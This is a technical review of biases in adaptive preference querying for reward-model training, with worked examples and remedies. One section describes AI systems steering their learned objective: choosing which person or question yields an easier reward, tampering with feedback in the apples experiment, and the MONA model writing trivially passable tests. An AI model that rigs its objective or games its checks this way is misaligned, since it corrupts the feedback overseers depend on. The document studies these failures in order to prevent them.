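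Constructed preferences differ from non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no preference. Non-attitudes add noise to adaptive querying, but constructed preferences depend on what is salient, which the previous query can determine. An annotator who has just compared two replies about medication errors may judge the next pair mainly on safety, while one who has just compared two jokes may judge it mainly on tone.

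The paper is mostly argument, but it also analyzes two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and it moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers did not cancel out. Those answers weren't necessarily meaningless, because the people who gave them may also have had different views. The analysis also doesn't show that earlier questions caused the inconsistency.

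### Does pooling annotators break the link?

RLHF rarely works like a staircase. Developers collect answers from many annotators in large batches, and each annotator gets a shuffled queue, so a person's last answer has no influence on the next pair they see. This sets the troublesome covariance in the calculation above to zero, leaving only the slight flattening that Fründ and colleagues described. For habits such as repeating or switching, the calculation therefore seems to matter little in standard batch collection. It is more relevant to a system that learns one user's preferences through live questions, because that system has no other people's answers to put between the user's own.

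Pooling people with different habits also helps. The strength of carry-over varies greatly from person to person, as *Stable perceptual phenotype of the magnitude of history biases* shows for judgements of orientation. If half the listeners in separate staircases had $h = 0.2$ and the other half had $h = -0.2$, the first group's slopes would be 17% too flat and the second group's 25% too steep, but the average would be only 4% too steep. But people doing the same task may share a habit. In the data from Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, observers who compared brightness tended to switch responses, and those who listened for tones tended to repeat them.

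Shuffling and pooling don't remove an influence that affects every annotator. Shuffling changes only the order of a batch. If the current policy writes every reply in the batch, all the annotators spend the week reading its style, and their standards may shift together. Their answers then shape the next batch, so the link that a staircase creates between one person's answers and later questions could develop more slowly across the whole workforce.

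Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a related argument about working conditions. They suggest that stress or distressing material may change what annotators reward, and that annotators under the same conditions may change in the same way. A reward model then learns the average over these states:

$$\bar p = \sum_s (\text{share of answers given in state } s) \times p_s$$

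Here $p_s$ is the chance that an annotator in state $s$ prefers reply A. Suppose A is the soothing reply, and annotators are evenly split when rested, but strain adds 1 to the log odds of preferring A, which raises its chance from 50% to 73%. If they give 30% of their answers under strain, A wins 57% of the time on average, and collecting more answers at the same rate of strain doesn't change that.

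Shared conditions also reduce how much developers learn from each extra answer. If the answers to a pair have a correlation of just 0.05 with one another, 100 of them are as informative as about 17 independent answers. High agreement among annotators is not reassuring here, because a shared influence makes them agree more.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measurements. The hypothesis would be hard to test on existing data because, as they point out, preference datasets usually don't record what each annotator had already read, how long they had been working, or when they took breaks.

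## Can the system steer its objective by choosing what to ask, or whom?

A system steers its objective when it chooses questions based on where the answers are likely to move that objective. The errors described so far can occur without this aim. A hearing test, for example, is not rewarded for finding a low threshold.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

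A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's choices change the objective it can expect to learn, and *unriggable* if they don't. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right objective is a fact about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
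|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, either one equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, they will disagree half the time, and then the choice of parent decides the career. The child can't exploit this without knowing what each parent will say. But no fact about the world determines the right career, because if the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the right career depends on which parent the child asks.

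In the riggable case, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask, and will even accept a lower reward to do so. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. If banking were the goal, asking the father would give a reward of 10 and asking the mother 9. If medicine were the goal, the rewards would be 1 and 0. Asking the father is better under either goal, yet the child asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal and gives a reward of 9, while the father's answer makes medicine the goal and gives only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a choice like this, which is certain to be worse under every possible objective.

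### Why a correct Bayesian learner cannot expect to steer

In an unriggable process, the expected objective is a martingale, meaning that its average value after the next answer equals its value now. For a Bayesian learner this follows from the rules of probability. Let θ be what the user wants, $q$ the question and $y$ the answer. Averaging the updated belief over the possible answers gives

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,P(\theta \mid y, q) = \sum_y P(\theta, y \mid q) = P(\theta)$$

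The last step assumes that asking the question doesn't change what the user wants.

For example, suppose a system estimates a 50% chance that a user wants short replies, and it asks, "Do you want short replies?" Users who want short replies say "yes" 90% of the time, and users who want detailed replies say "yes" 40% of the time. There is a 65% chance of a "yes", which would raise the estimate to 69%, and a 35% chance of a "no", which would lower it to 14%. The average estimate after the answer is 0.65 × 69% + 0.35 × 14%, which is still 50%. The system can pick a question that will probably move its estimate in a given direction, but the less likely answer would then move it further the other way.

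Asking can still increase the average reward. When the parents agree, a child who goes into banking without asking has a 50% chance of earning 10, an average of 5. A child who asks first earns 10 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 5.5. The extra 0.5 comes from becoming a doctor when medicine is the right goal, so it is a reward for learning.

The argument fails if the system has the wrong model of how people answer. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes this habit, called acquiescence bias, as well documented. Suppose the users above answer as before, but the system assumes that people say "yes" 80% of the time when they want what the question proposes and 20% of the time when they don't.

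| Question | Belief in "short" after "yes" | Belief in "short" after "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want short replies?" | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| "Do you want detailed replies?" | 20% | 80% | 41% |

The wording alone now moves the average belief by 18 percentage points. If the habit of saying "yes" is stronger, asking more questions makes the error worse. If users who want detailed replies say "yes" to short ones 60% of the time, 20 independent answers will typically include 12 that say "yes" and 8 that say "no". Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "no" divides them by 4, so the system ends up with odds of 256 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion.

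A wrong model of the person answering can also let the system steer its objective. A planner that used this model would predict no advantage in choosing one wording of a question over another. Reinforcement learning can exploit an advantage without predicting it, because it reinforces whatever preceded high reward. The risk is therefore greatest when a policy learns from real people's answers while a simpler, fixed model interprets those answers.

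### When the average stays the same but the objective is reversed

An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent swaps the rewards, it is rewarded for losing, whichever side it plays, and losing is much easier than winning.

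Something similar could happen with preference queries. Suppose a system always ends up estimating that half its users want a rough sketch and half want a full solution, but arranges its questions so that the sketches go with the hard tasks. An audit of the overall shares would not detect this.

The proposed remedy is to define the objective by what people would have said if the system had followed some fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write that goal itself. Telling it to maximise the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on removes this incentive, because nothing the agent writes is evidence about what that goal would have been.

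The paper tests this on a grid of twelve squares. Money worth 10 to a banker lies one step from the start, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies one step the other way. The father is one step away, the mother is two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gets half of each career's reward. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say. The paper also uses her answer as the correct one when scoring both agents.

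| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its reward by its own measure | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

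In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer that is already certain, because the money counts in full only once it hears that answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because either parent's answer would replace a half-share in banking with medicine. An agent can therefore also steer its objective by not asking a question, which would be hard to spot in a log of queries.

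The counterfactual agent does well partly because the experiment defines the mother's answer as correct. In practice, someone would have to choose the default policy and estimate what people would have said under it.

### Which systems have an incentive to steer

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the mother will say "banker" and a 40% chance that the father will. Asking either parent yields 0.97 bits of information on average, so a rule that selects questions for information ranks them equally. But a child rewarded according to the resulting career has an expected reward of 6.4 from asking the mother and 4.6 from asking the father.

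Like the indifferent rule, some selection rules give no extra credit for a convenient answer, though they can still distort what a system learns. Examples include information gain and the rule in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which selects questions about the decisions the agent is least certain of. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a matching conclusion for planning agents. If an agent pursues the intended objective and treats people's answers only as evidence about it, its only reason to affect those answers is to make them more informative.

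A system has an incentive to steer its objective when people's answers determine that objective and training also rewards the system's choice of questions according to how well it later does by that objective. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers a way to identify the direction of this incentive. The system has an incentive to steer towards a particular objective if that objective is the most likely outcome under every optimal policy but would not be the most likely outcome if the system did nothing.

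Standard RLHF mostly lacks the second condition. Each round rewards the policy for its scores under the current reward model, not for how its replies will change the next one. Letting the policy influence which questions people answer therefore doesn't by itself give it an incentive to steer. An assistant trained on whole conversations is more exposed to this incentive. If it asks what a user wants, acts on the answer and then gets a satisfaction rating, the rating also rewards the question. Developers could introduce the same pressure themselves by trying several ways of asking and keeping the one that ended with the highest learned score.

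### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which an action corrupts the feedback about itself. The method draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor gives feedback on the other. Training then makes only the judged action more or less likely.

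Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any feedback given at that moment. It does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved approval | Feedback on the action taken | Average feedback with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, pressing the button scores 9 more than working. With decoupling, both actions benefit from the button equally often, so working scores 1 more, which is the true difference.

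The proof is short. Let $k$ be the action the supervisor judges, $\delta(k)$ the deserved approval and $c$ the corruption caused by the action taken. A policy-gradient update moves the policy on average by

$$E\big[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = E\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. The corruption splits off into its own term because $k$ is independent of the action taken. That term is zero, since probabilities have to add up to one and cannot all rise together.

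Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, so agents could tamper with it by pushing the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that considered only the supervisor's immediate approval of each action tampered in 18%, and adding decoupling lowered this to 6%. An agent whose feedback could not be corrupted also moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. The approval came from a trained network, and each result averages only two runs.

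The guarantee holds only if the corruption affects all feedback equally. It fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", the paper's term for actions that raise feedback specifically about themselves. If the button added 10 only to judgements of button-pressing, an agent that pressed it with probability $p$ would get average feedback of $10p$ for pressing it. Training would then favour the button once $p$ exceeded 10%.

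For preference queries, this exception matters more than the rule. Comparing two replies already cancels most changes in how generously an annotator rates, but a reply that persuades the annotator that confident answers are best makes them favour replies like it. Decoupling also doesn't help with outputs that the policy has stopped producing.

### Choosing whom to ask

The child steers by choosing whom to ask. Research on choosing annotators has mostly ruled this out by assumption. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* assumes that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in consistency and cost. Its algorithm plans ahead for reward, as the child does, but the learning process is uninfluenceable because the teachers' answers are evidence about a utility function that nothing can change. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), which draws questions at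 random and picks the teacher expected to be most informative, also assumes that there is one correct reward model.

Under that assumption, the best teacher to ask is sometimes an inconsistent one. In the conference-recommendation task, the system knows that a student prefers applied papers to benchmark papers, but the right conference depends on whether the gap in value between the two kinds of paper is 3 or 1. A nearly perfect teacher picks the applied paper every time either way. A teacher whose consistency parameter is 0.5 picks it 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% if it is 1, so the system can infer the gap from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

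Consistency is a poor guide to whom to ask when annotators want different things. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer cautious replies and choose them 73% of the time, while the other 30% prefer blunt replies and choose them 95% of the time. Cautious replies get 53% of the choices if the system asks annotators at random, but 5% if it always asks the most consistent annotators, a heuristic that *Active teacher selection for reward learning* attributes to earlier work.

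An incentive to steer the objective would make this worse, even if the system knew little about individuals. Training would only have to pick up a correlation between sending queries to one group, or at one time of day, and ending up with objectives that are easier to satisfy.

### Questions that the model writes itself

A model that writes its own questions has far more ways to influence the answer than one that picks them from a list. Whether it gains from influencing the answer depends on how training measures success.

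Most recent work measures success against a target that the question cannot change. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), asking earns more reward than answering directly when it raises expected accuracy by more than the penalty for asking. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a complete user profile, removes the answers one at a time, and trains a model to ask the questions that restore them. *SpeakRL* (2025) instead uses a language model to judge the quality of the question. This gives no direct reward for a convenient answer, but it could encourage questions that only score well with the judge.

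*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) shows that a model in training can do worse when it scores its own questions. In the paper's main task, a user asks about a financial table but leaves out something essential, such as the year. The model gets a reward for a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable according to a frozen copy of the model. When the model in training did the scoring instead, answer quality fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous requests, down from 87%. These results come from single training runs, but the drops are large.

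The model also sometimes failed by writing a question together with a plausible answer and continuing without waiting for the user to reply. These failures were about twice as common when training omitted a bonus for asking about ambiguous requests and a penalty for asking about clear ones.

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a question according to how much the reply changes what the model does next. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but it rewards any change, useful or not. They checked whether generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?" could exploit this. Their full method reduces the weight of the information reward when attempts at the same task already differ in success. Among the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, generic questions made up 12% with this safeguard and 31% without it. Removing the safeguard also lengthened conversations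 from 10.4 turns to 13.5. A reward for information can therefore favour poor questions, although the generic questions here drew out long replies and did not change what the user wanted.

A model can also tell people what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied robots that ask preference questions about task features they are still unsure of and tell the person which features to attend to. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and they worked better together. The benefit depends on the robot directing attention to what it doesn't know. Similar explanations could direct attention to whatever the robot already does well, if training rewarded that.

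### Do trained models favour convenient questions?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether models trained on human answers learn to prefer questions that lead to easier objectives. Existing experiments on clarifying questions could hardly detect such a preference. The simulated users in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) answer strictly from a fixed intention, and those in *When and What to Ask* (2026) reveal fixed requirements when asked about them. Leading questions are not supposed to change what these users want. Language models may also respond to leading questions differently from people. Braun found that rewording questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed models' answers, and concluded that models are poor substitutes for people in surveys.

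The closest evidence comes from a programming experiment. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test cases for a problem and then a program, which was scored partly on those tests. Training rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. For a program meant to recognise prime numbers, for example, the tests might be 4, 6, 8 and 9, so one that always answers "no" would pass. The model's programs came to score higher on its own tests but continued to score poorly on a separate set of good tests.

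Those tests were all valid, and the harm came from how they were selected, as it would with convenient preference questions. The effect disappeared when each step was trained only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of its usefulness, so that writing an easy test brought no later reward. But Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to produce the problem, and no people answered questions in it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find this strategy when it is rewarded, but not how often real preference training rewards it.

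Models may also choose questions badly even when no answer is rewarded more than another. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing examples and being told whether they fit. The models tended to propose examples that fitted their current guess. One version of Qwen3-32B proposed about seven such examples for every one that contradicted its guess. Among models that reason before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. The models tested are no longer the most capable. Their habit is not steering, since "yes" and "no" were rewarded equally, but it means that a lopsided set of questions is weak evidence of an incentive to steer.

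A direct test could offer a model two equally informative questions, one of which usually leads to an objective that is easier to satisfy. One copy of the model would be rewarded according to the objective it learned from the answers, and another according to an objective that the answers could not change. If only the first copy came to prefer the question that usually led to the easier objective, the likely cause would be that its reward depended on the answers.

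## What corrects these biases, and at what cost?

Each of the four effects needs its own remedy.

| Effect | What reduces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error in small samples | Fresh answers for the fit, more lopsided questions, bias-reduced fitting | Extra answers or less precise rankings |
| An objective that depends on the mix of questions | Weighting answers to match a target mix | Noisier estimates |
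| Answers altered by earlier questions | Interleaving, shuffling, a history term in the model | Slower adaptation |
| Steering | Decoupled approval, rewards that the answers cannot change | Someone has to define success in another way |

### Fresh answers and better-placed questions

The most reliable way to correct slope bias is to exclude from the fit the answers used to choose the questions, as in the staircase that played every tone twice. But discarding half the answers raises the standard error of every estimate by 41%.

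A cheaper correction adjusts only the scale of the reward model's scores. Developers fit the model to all the answers, collect some fresh ones, and multiply every score by the single factor that makes the predictions match the fresh answers. If the model predicts a 92-to-8 split on each pair, 500 fresh answers give the factor a standard error of about 0.07. A single factor can't correct scores that are inflated more on some topics than on others, so cooking and medical questions might each need their own.

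Another option is to ask more questions that help estimate the slope. Leek and colleagues cite an older recommendation to place trials one standard deviation on either side of the midpoint, where people answer "yes" 84% or 16% of the time. If the psychometric function is a cumulative bell curve, these trials provide 69% as much information about the midpoint as trials placed exactly there. They also provide 72% of the maximum information about the curve's standard deviation, which is smaller when the slope is steeper.

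Better placement of questions makes the slope estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. In *Signal detection theory and vestibular perception*, Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2012) simulated people judging whether they had moved left or right. They compared a staircase that settles where 79% of answers are correct with a procedure that aims for 90%. After 200 trials, aiming for 90% lowered the typical error in the spread from 12% to 10% of its true value, but raised the error in the midpoint from 10% to 12% of the spread. After 50 trials, both procedures underestimated the spread by 7%.

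For preference queries, the equivalent is to include pairs whose predicted scores differ by about 2.4 points. The reward model then learns more about the scale of its scores and less about which of two similar replies is better.

### Bias-reduced fitting

Chaudhuri and Merfeld also changed how the curve is fitted. The bias of a maximum-likelihood estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, and a standard formula gives the largest part of this bias from the levels tested and the fitted curve. Their algorithm subtracts that part at every step of the fitting.

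For a single pair of replies, the logistic version adds half an answer to each reply's count. If 8 of 10 people prefer reply A, the usual estimate of the score difference is log(8/2) = 1.39, and the bias-reduced estimate is log(8.5/2.5) = 1.22. If all 10 prefer A, the usual estimate is infinite and the bias-reduced estimate is log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04.

The table shows the average estimated spread in their simulations, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The true spread is 1, and an estimate below 1 means the curve is too steep.

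| Simulated test | Ordinary fit | Bias-reduced fit |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 25 trials | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 1.08 ± 0.42 |
| Staircase, 50 trials | 0.93 ± 0.26 | 1.01 ± 0.27 |
| Fixed levels, 50 trials | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.27 |

With 50 staircase trials, the correction removes nearly all the bias and adds almost no noise. Simple rescaling is much noisier. Multiplying the ordinary 25-trial estimates by 1.38 also brings their average to 1.00, but it raises their standard deviation to 0.63. Leek and colleagues' conversion formulas have the same drawback. For 50 trials with two alternatives and a target of 71% correct, they increase the relative error in the slope by about 50%.

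The last row of the table shows that the method overcorrects when the levels are fixed in advance. Chaudhuri and Merfeld also say it is unclear how the bias in the formula relates to the bias that staircases cause. Correcting the midpoint and spread directly did not work, so they had to correct the two coefficients of the underlying straight line and then convert them. Success with staircases is therefore only modest evidence that the method would work for reward models. The formula also needs a matrix with a row for every parameter, which is practical for a single linear layer like the one Zhao and Jun trained, but not for a whole language model.

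### Weighting answers to match a target

More answers do not cure active learning bias, which comes from an unrepresentative mix of questions. Assuming noisier answers reduces it, as Sloman and colleagues found, and Nash learning avoids forcing all preferences onto one scale. A more general remedy, importance weighting, multiplies each answer's contribution to the loss by

$$w = \frac{\text{frequency in the target mix}}{\text{probability of selection}}$$

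Suppose a selection rule picks even pairs 90% of the time and lopsided pairs 10% of the time, but the target mix is half and half. Answers about even pairs get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and answers about lopsided pairs get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Out of 1,000 answers, the 900 about even pairs have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 about lopsided pairs.

This restores the target mix, but half the result now depends on only 100 answers. If both kinds of answer are equally noisy, the weighted answers are as precise as a smaller number drawn directly from the target mix:

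$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

The loss grows quickly as selection becomes more one-sided.

| Share of questions about even pairs | What 1,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 840 |
| 90% | 360 |
| 99% | 40 |

Weighting can't correct the bias of a rule that always asks about the top-scoring pair. Every other pair has a selection probability of zero, so its weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no answers about it to weight. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest two ways to make such a rule random. It can turn the scores into probabilities, so that higher-scoring pairs are more likely to be chosen, or it can pick a pair completely at random some of the time.

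Occasional random picks are simple, but reweighting them wastes many of the answers. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate pairs and 10% of picks are random. With the weights above, each random pick gets a weight of 10 and each top-scoring pick about 0.0001. A thousand answers are then worth only about 100, because the 900 from top-scoring picks count for almost nothing. Turning scores into probabilities usually wastes less, provided the probabilities are not too uneven.

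These weights also assume that a pair can come up again. If each pair comes up only once, later picks represent only the pairs that remain. Farquhar and colleagues therefore derive a different weight for the $m$-th answer:

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the pool, $M$ is the number of questions asked in total, and $q_m$ is the probability that the rule would pick this pair. Random selection gives $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, so every weight is 1. In a large pool, a pair twice as likely to be picked as under random selection gets a weight of about a half. If people answer every question in the pool, all the weights are 1 because there is no selection bias to correct.

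Weighting can even reduce noise if the rule favours the pairs with the largest losses. Suppose a pool contains two pairs with losses of 3 and 1, so the average is 2. A rule that picks them with probabilities of 75% and 25% gives them weights of 2/3 and 2. Each pair then has a weighted loss of 2, so a single answer gives the exact average. No real rule can do this, because the losses aren't known when the pairs are chosen.

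### Why the correction can hurt a flexible model

When Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, the weights brought it close to the line they would have got by labelling the whole pool. They also trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to classify images of handwritten digits. There the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, but the networks became slightly less accurate on new images.

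Two errors had been cancelling each other. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Active selection favours hard examples, which push the training loss up. Weighting removed only the error caused by active selection.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights mainly for simple models and for evaluating finished ones, where overfitting no longer matters. The weights could help or hurt reward models. These are flexible networks, but they learn from many more answers than the image classifiers did, which reduces overfitting. They are also limited to a single score per output, however flexible they are. Developers could train one version with weights and one without, then compare them on randomly chosen questions.

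### Reusing old answers after the policy changes

The target mix can also be the replies that the current policy writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

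In the bread example with β = 1, comparisons of A with B get a weight of 2.0, those of A with C get 0.75, and those of B with C get 0.28. These weights focus the reward model's training on the replies that matter now, without requiring anyone to answer new questions.

In an experiment on summarising posts, the method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model judged the summaries.

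The weights may not explain much of this gain. A language model's probability for a reply is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so small changes in them compound. If the new policy makes every token 5% more likely, a pair of 100-token replies gets a weight of about 17,000. To limit the noise, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces 17,000 to 1.01.

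They also changed the penalty to limit departures from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing the penalty alone raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after retraining the reward model once and 71.7% after retraining it twice. Most of the improvement therefore came with the new penalty, which no longer limits how far the policy can move in the long run.

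The method also requires the original policy's probabilities, so it doesn't suit comparisons collected from an unknown mix of models. And if the original policy never produced a certain kind of reply, there are no answers about it to reweight.

### Choosing a target before collecting answers

Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, designed selection and correction together. They compare language models' replies to learn which model suits each kind of prompt. The selection rule picks a pair of models with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted share of people who prefer the first model's reply. It picks pairs with $p$ near 1/2 most often, but the method keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1, so every pair can still be picked.

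Someone also decides in advance how much each pair should count in the scores, such as giving all pairs equal weight, so the selection rule no longer determines the target by default.

To correct errors in the predictions, the method adds a term whenever a pair comes up:

$$\frac{\text{answer} - \text{prediction}}{\text{probability of selection}}$$

Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people prefer A to B, the true share is 70%, and the rule picks this pair 20% of the time. When the pair is picked, the term averages 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. It is zero in the other 80% of rounds, so its overall average is 0.1, which equals the prediction's error. The drawback is again noise, because each answer contributes either +2 or −3.

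The gains depended heavily on the models being compared. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that six language models had answered, 100 adaptively chosen comparisons were enough to predict nearly 80% of preferences, while 100 random comparisons did little better than guessing. For five leading models on a newer dataset, neither approach did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons. Roy and colleagues suggest that the best models have become too similar to distinguish using broad categories of prompt. These experiments compared ways of selecting pairs, so they do not show how much the correction contributed.

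### When an AI judge supplies the answers

Developers often save money by having an AI judge answer most of the questions, but adaptive selection can then stop the judge's errors from cancelling out. Suppose a judge favours long replies by 10 percentage points too much on coding questions and 10 points too little on essay questions. The average error is zero if the two types are equally common, but 6 points in favour of long replies if the selection rule takes 80% of its questions from coding and the rest from essays.

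Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, fit human preferences and the judge's deviations from them at the same time. Their rule favours pairs whose answers help to tell the two apart. With one parameter for each, the information that remains about human preferences is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

Here $A$ is the apparent information about human preferences, $D$ is the information about the judge's deviation, and $C$ measures how similarly the preferences and the deviation would change the answers. If $A$ and $D$ are both 1 and $C$ is 0.8, only 0.36 of the information about preferences remains. A set of questions that looks highly informative may therefore provide only about a third of the information it appears to.

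Selection rules were tested on stored comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges and a small number of human answers. The table gives each policy's regret, or how much worse the policy is than one based on a separate set of human choices.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
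| Most informative, ignoring the judge's deviations | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Most informative, allowing for them | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Allowing for the judge's deviations lowered regret by 29%. Asking about the most uncertain pairs was worse than collecting no new answers. The share of human choices predicted correctly hardly differed between the rules, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed most of these differences.

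The method needs a history of comparisons that both people and the judge have answered. Du and colleagues used 8,575 of them to learn how the judges deviate. In a simulation with less history, the simpler rule did better. The two rules were about level when the history was as large as the new set of judge answers, and the adjusted rule did better when it was twice as large.

### Reducing carry-over between questions

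In a single staircase, a habit of strength $h$ changes the fitted slope from $b$ to $b/(1+h)$, because the previous answer sets the current level. Interleaving weakens that link by running several staircases at once and picking one at random for each trial. With $K$ similar staircases, the previous answer comes from the same one only $1/K$ of the time. In the earlier straight-line calculation, answers from the other staircases are uncorrelated with the current level, so the fitted slope becomes

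$$\frac{b}{1 + h/K}$$

| Staircases | Error in the slope for $h = 0.2$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% too flat |
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 2% |

Each staircase has to find the threshold separately, so if that takes five trials, ten staircases need 50 trials to do it. Strictly alternating between two staircases would completely remove the effect of the previous answer, but the answer two trials back would always come from the same staircase, and people might notice the pattern.

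A system that learns one user's preferences could put questions about tone or formality between questions about length, so that a user who chooses a short reply is not immediately offered an even shorter one.

Shuffling breaks the link more thoroughly. The system selects a whole batch of questions and presents them in random order, which leaves only a slight flattening. But no answer can influence the selection until the batch is finished, so the system may ask several questions when one would have been enough. If the batch shares one style, mixing in replies from older policies would give annotators a more stable standard of comparison.

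A history term estimates the carry-over instead of preventing it. *Adaptation and serial choice bias for low-level visual features* uses a psychometric function with a shift term to measure how one stimulus affects judgements of the next. The researchers had too few trials to fit the function well for every participant, so they pooled the data from everyone in a group, which hides differences between people.

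In a reward model, the extra term would be $h$ times the annotator's previous choice, added to the score difference. Estimating $h$ takes almost no extra data if the order is random. In a staircase, the previous answer and the current level are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. If one step changes the chance of a "yes" by 10 percentage points, the correlation is about −0.3, and estimating the slope equally well takes about 11% more trials. The correction also requires records of what each annotator saw and in what order.

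### How many queries to choose at random

Several of these remedies work better if developers reserve some queries for random selection. Every pair then has a known chance of being chosen, and the answers to the random queries can reveal distortions that nobody thought to look for. The pairs should come from the target mix, not just from the current policy, which may have stopped writing the replies that the reward model underrates. Stored replies from earlier versions can supply those missing replies.

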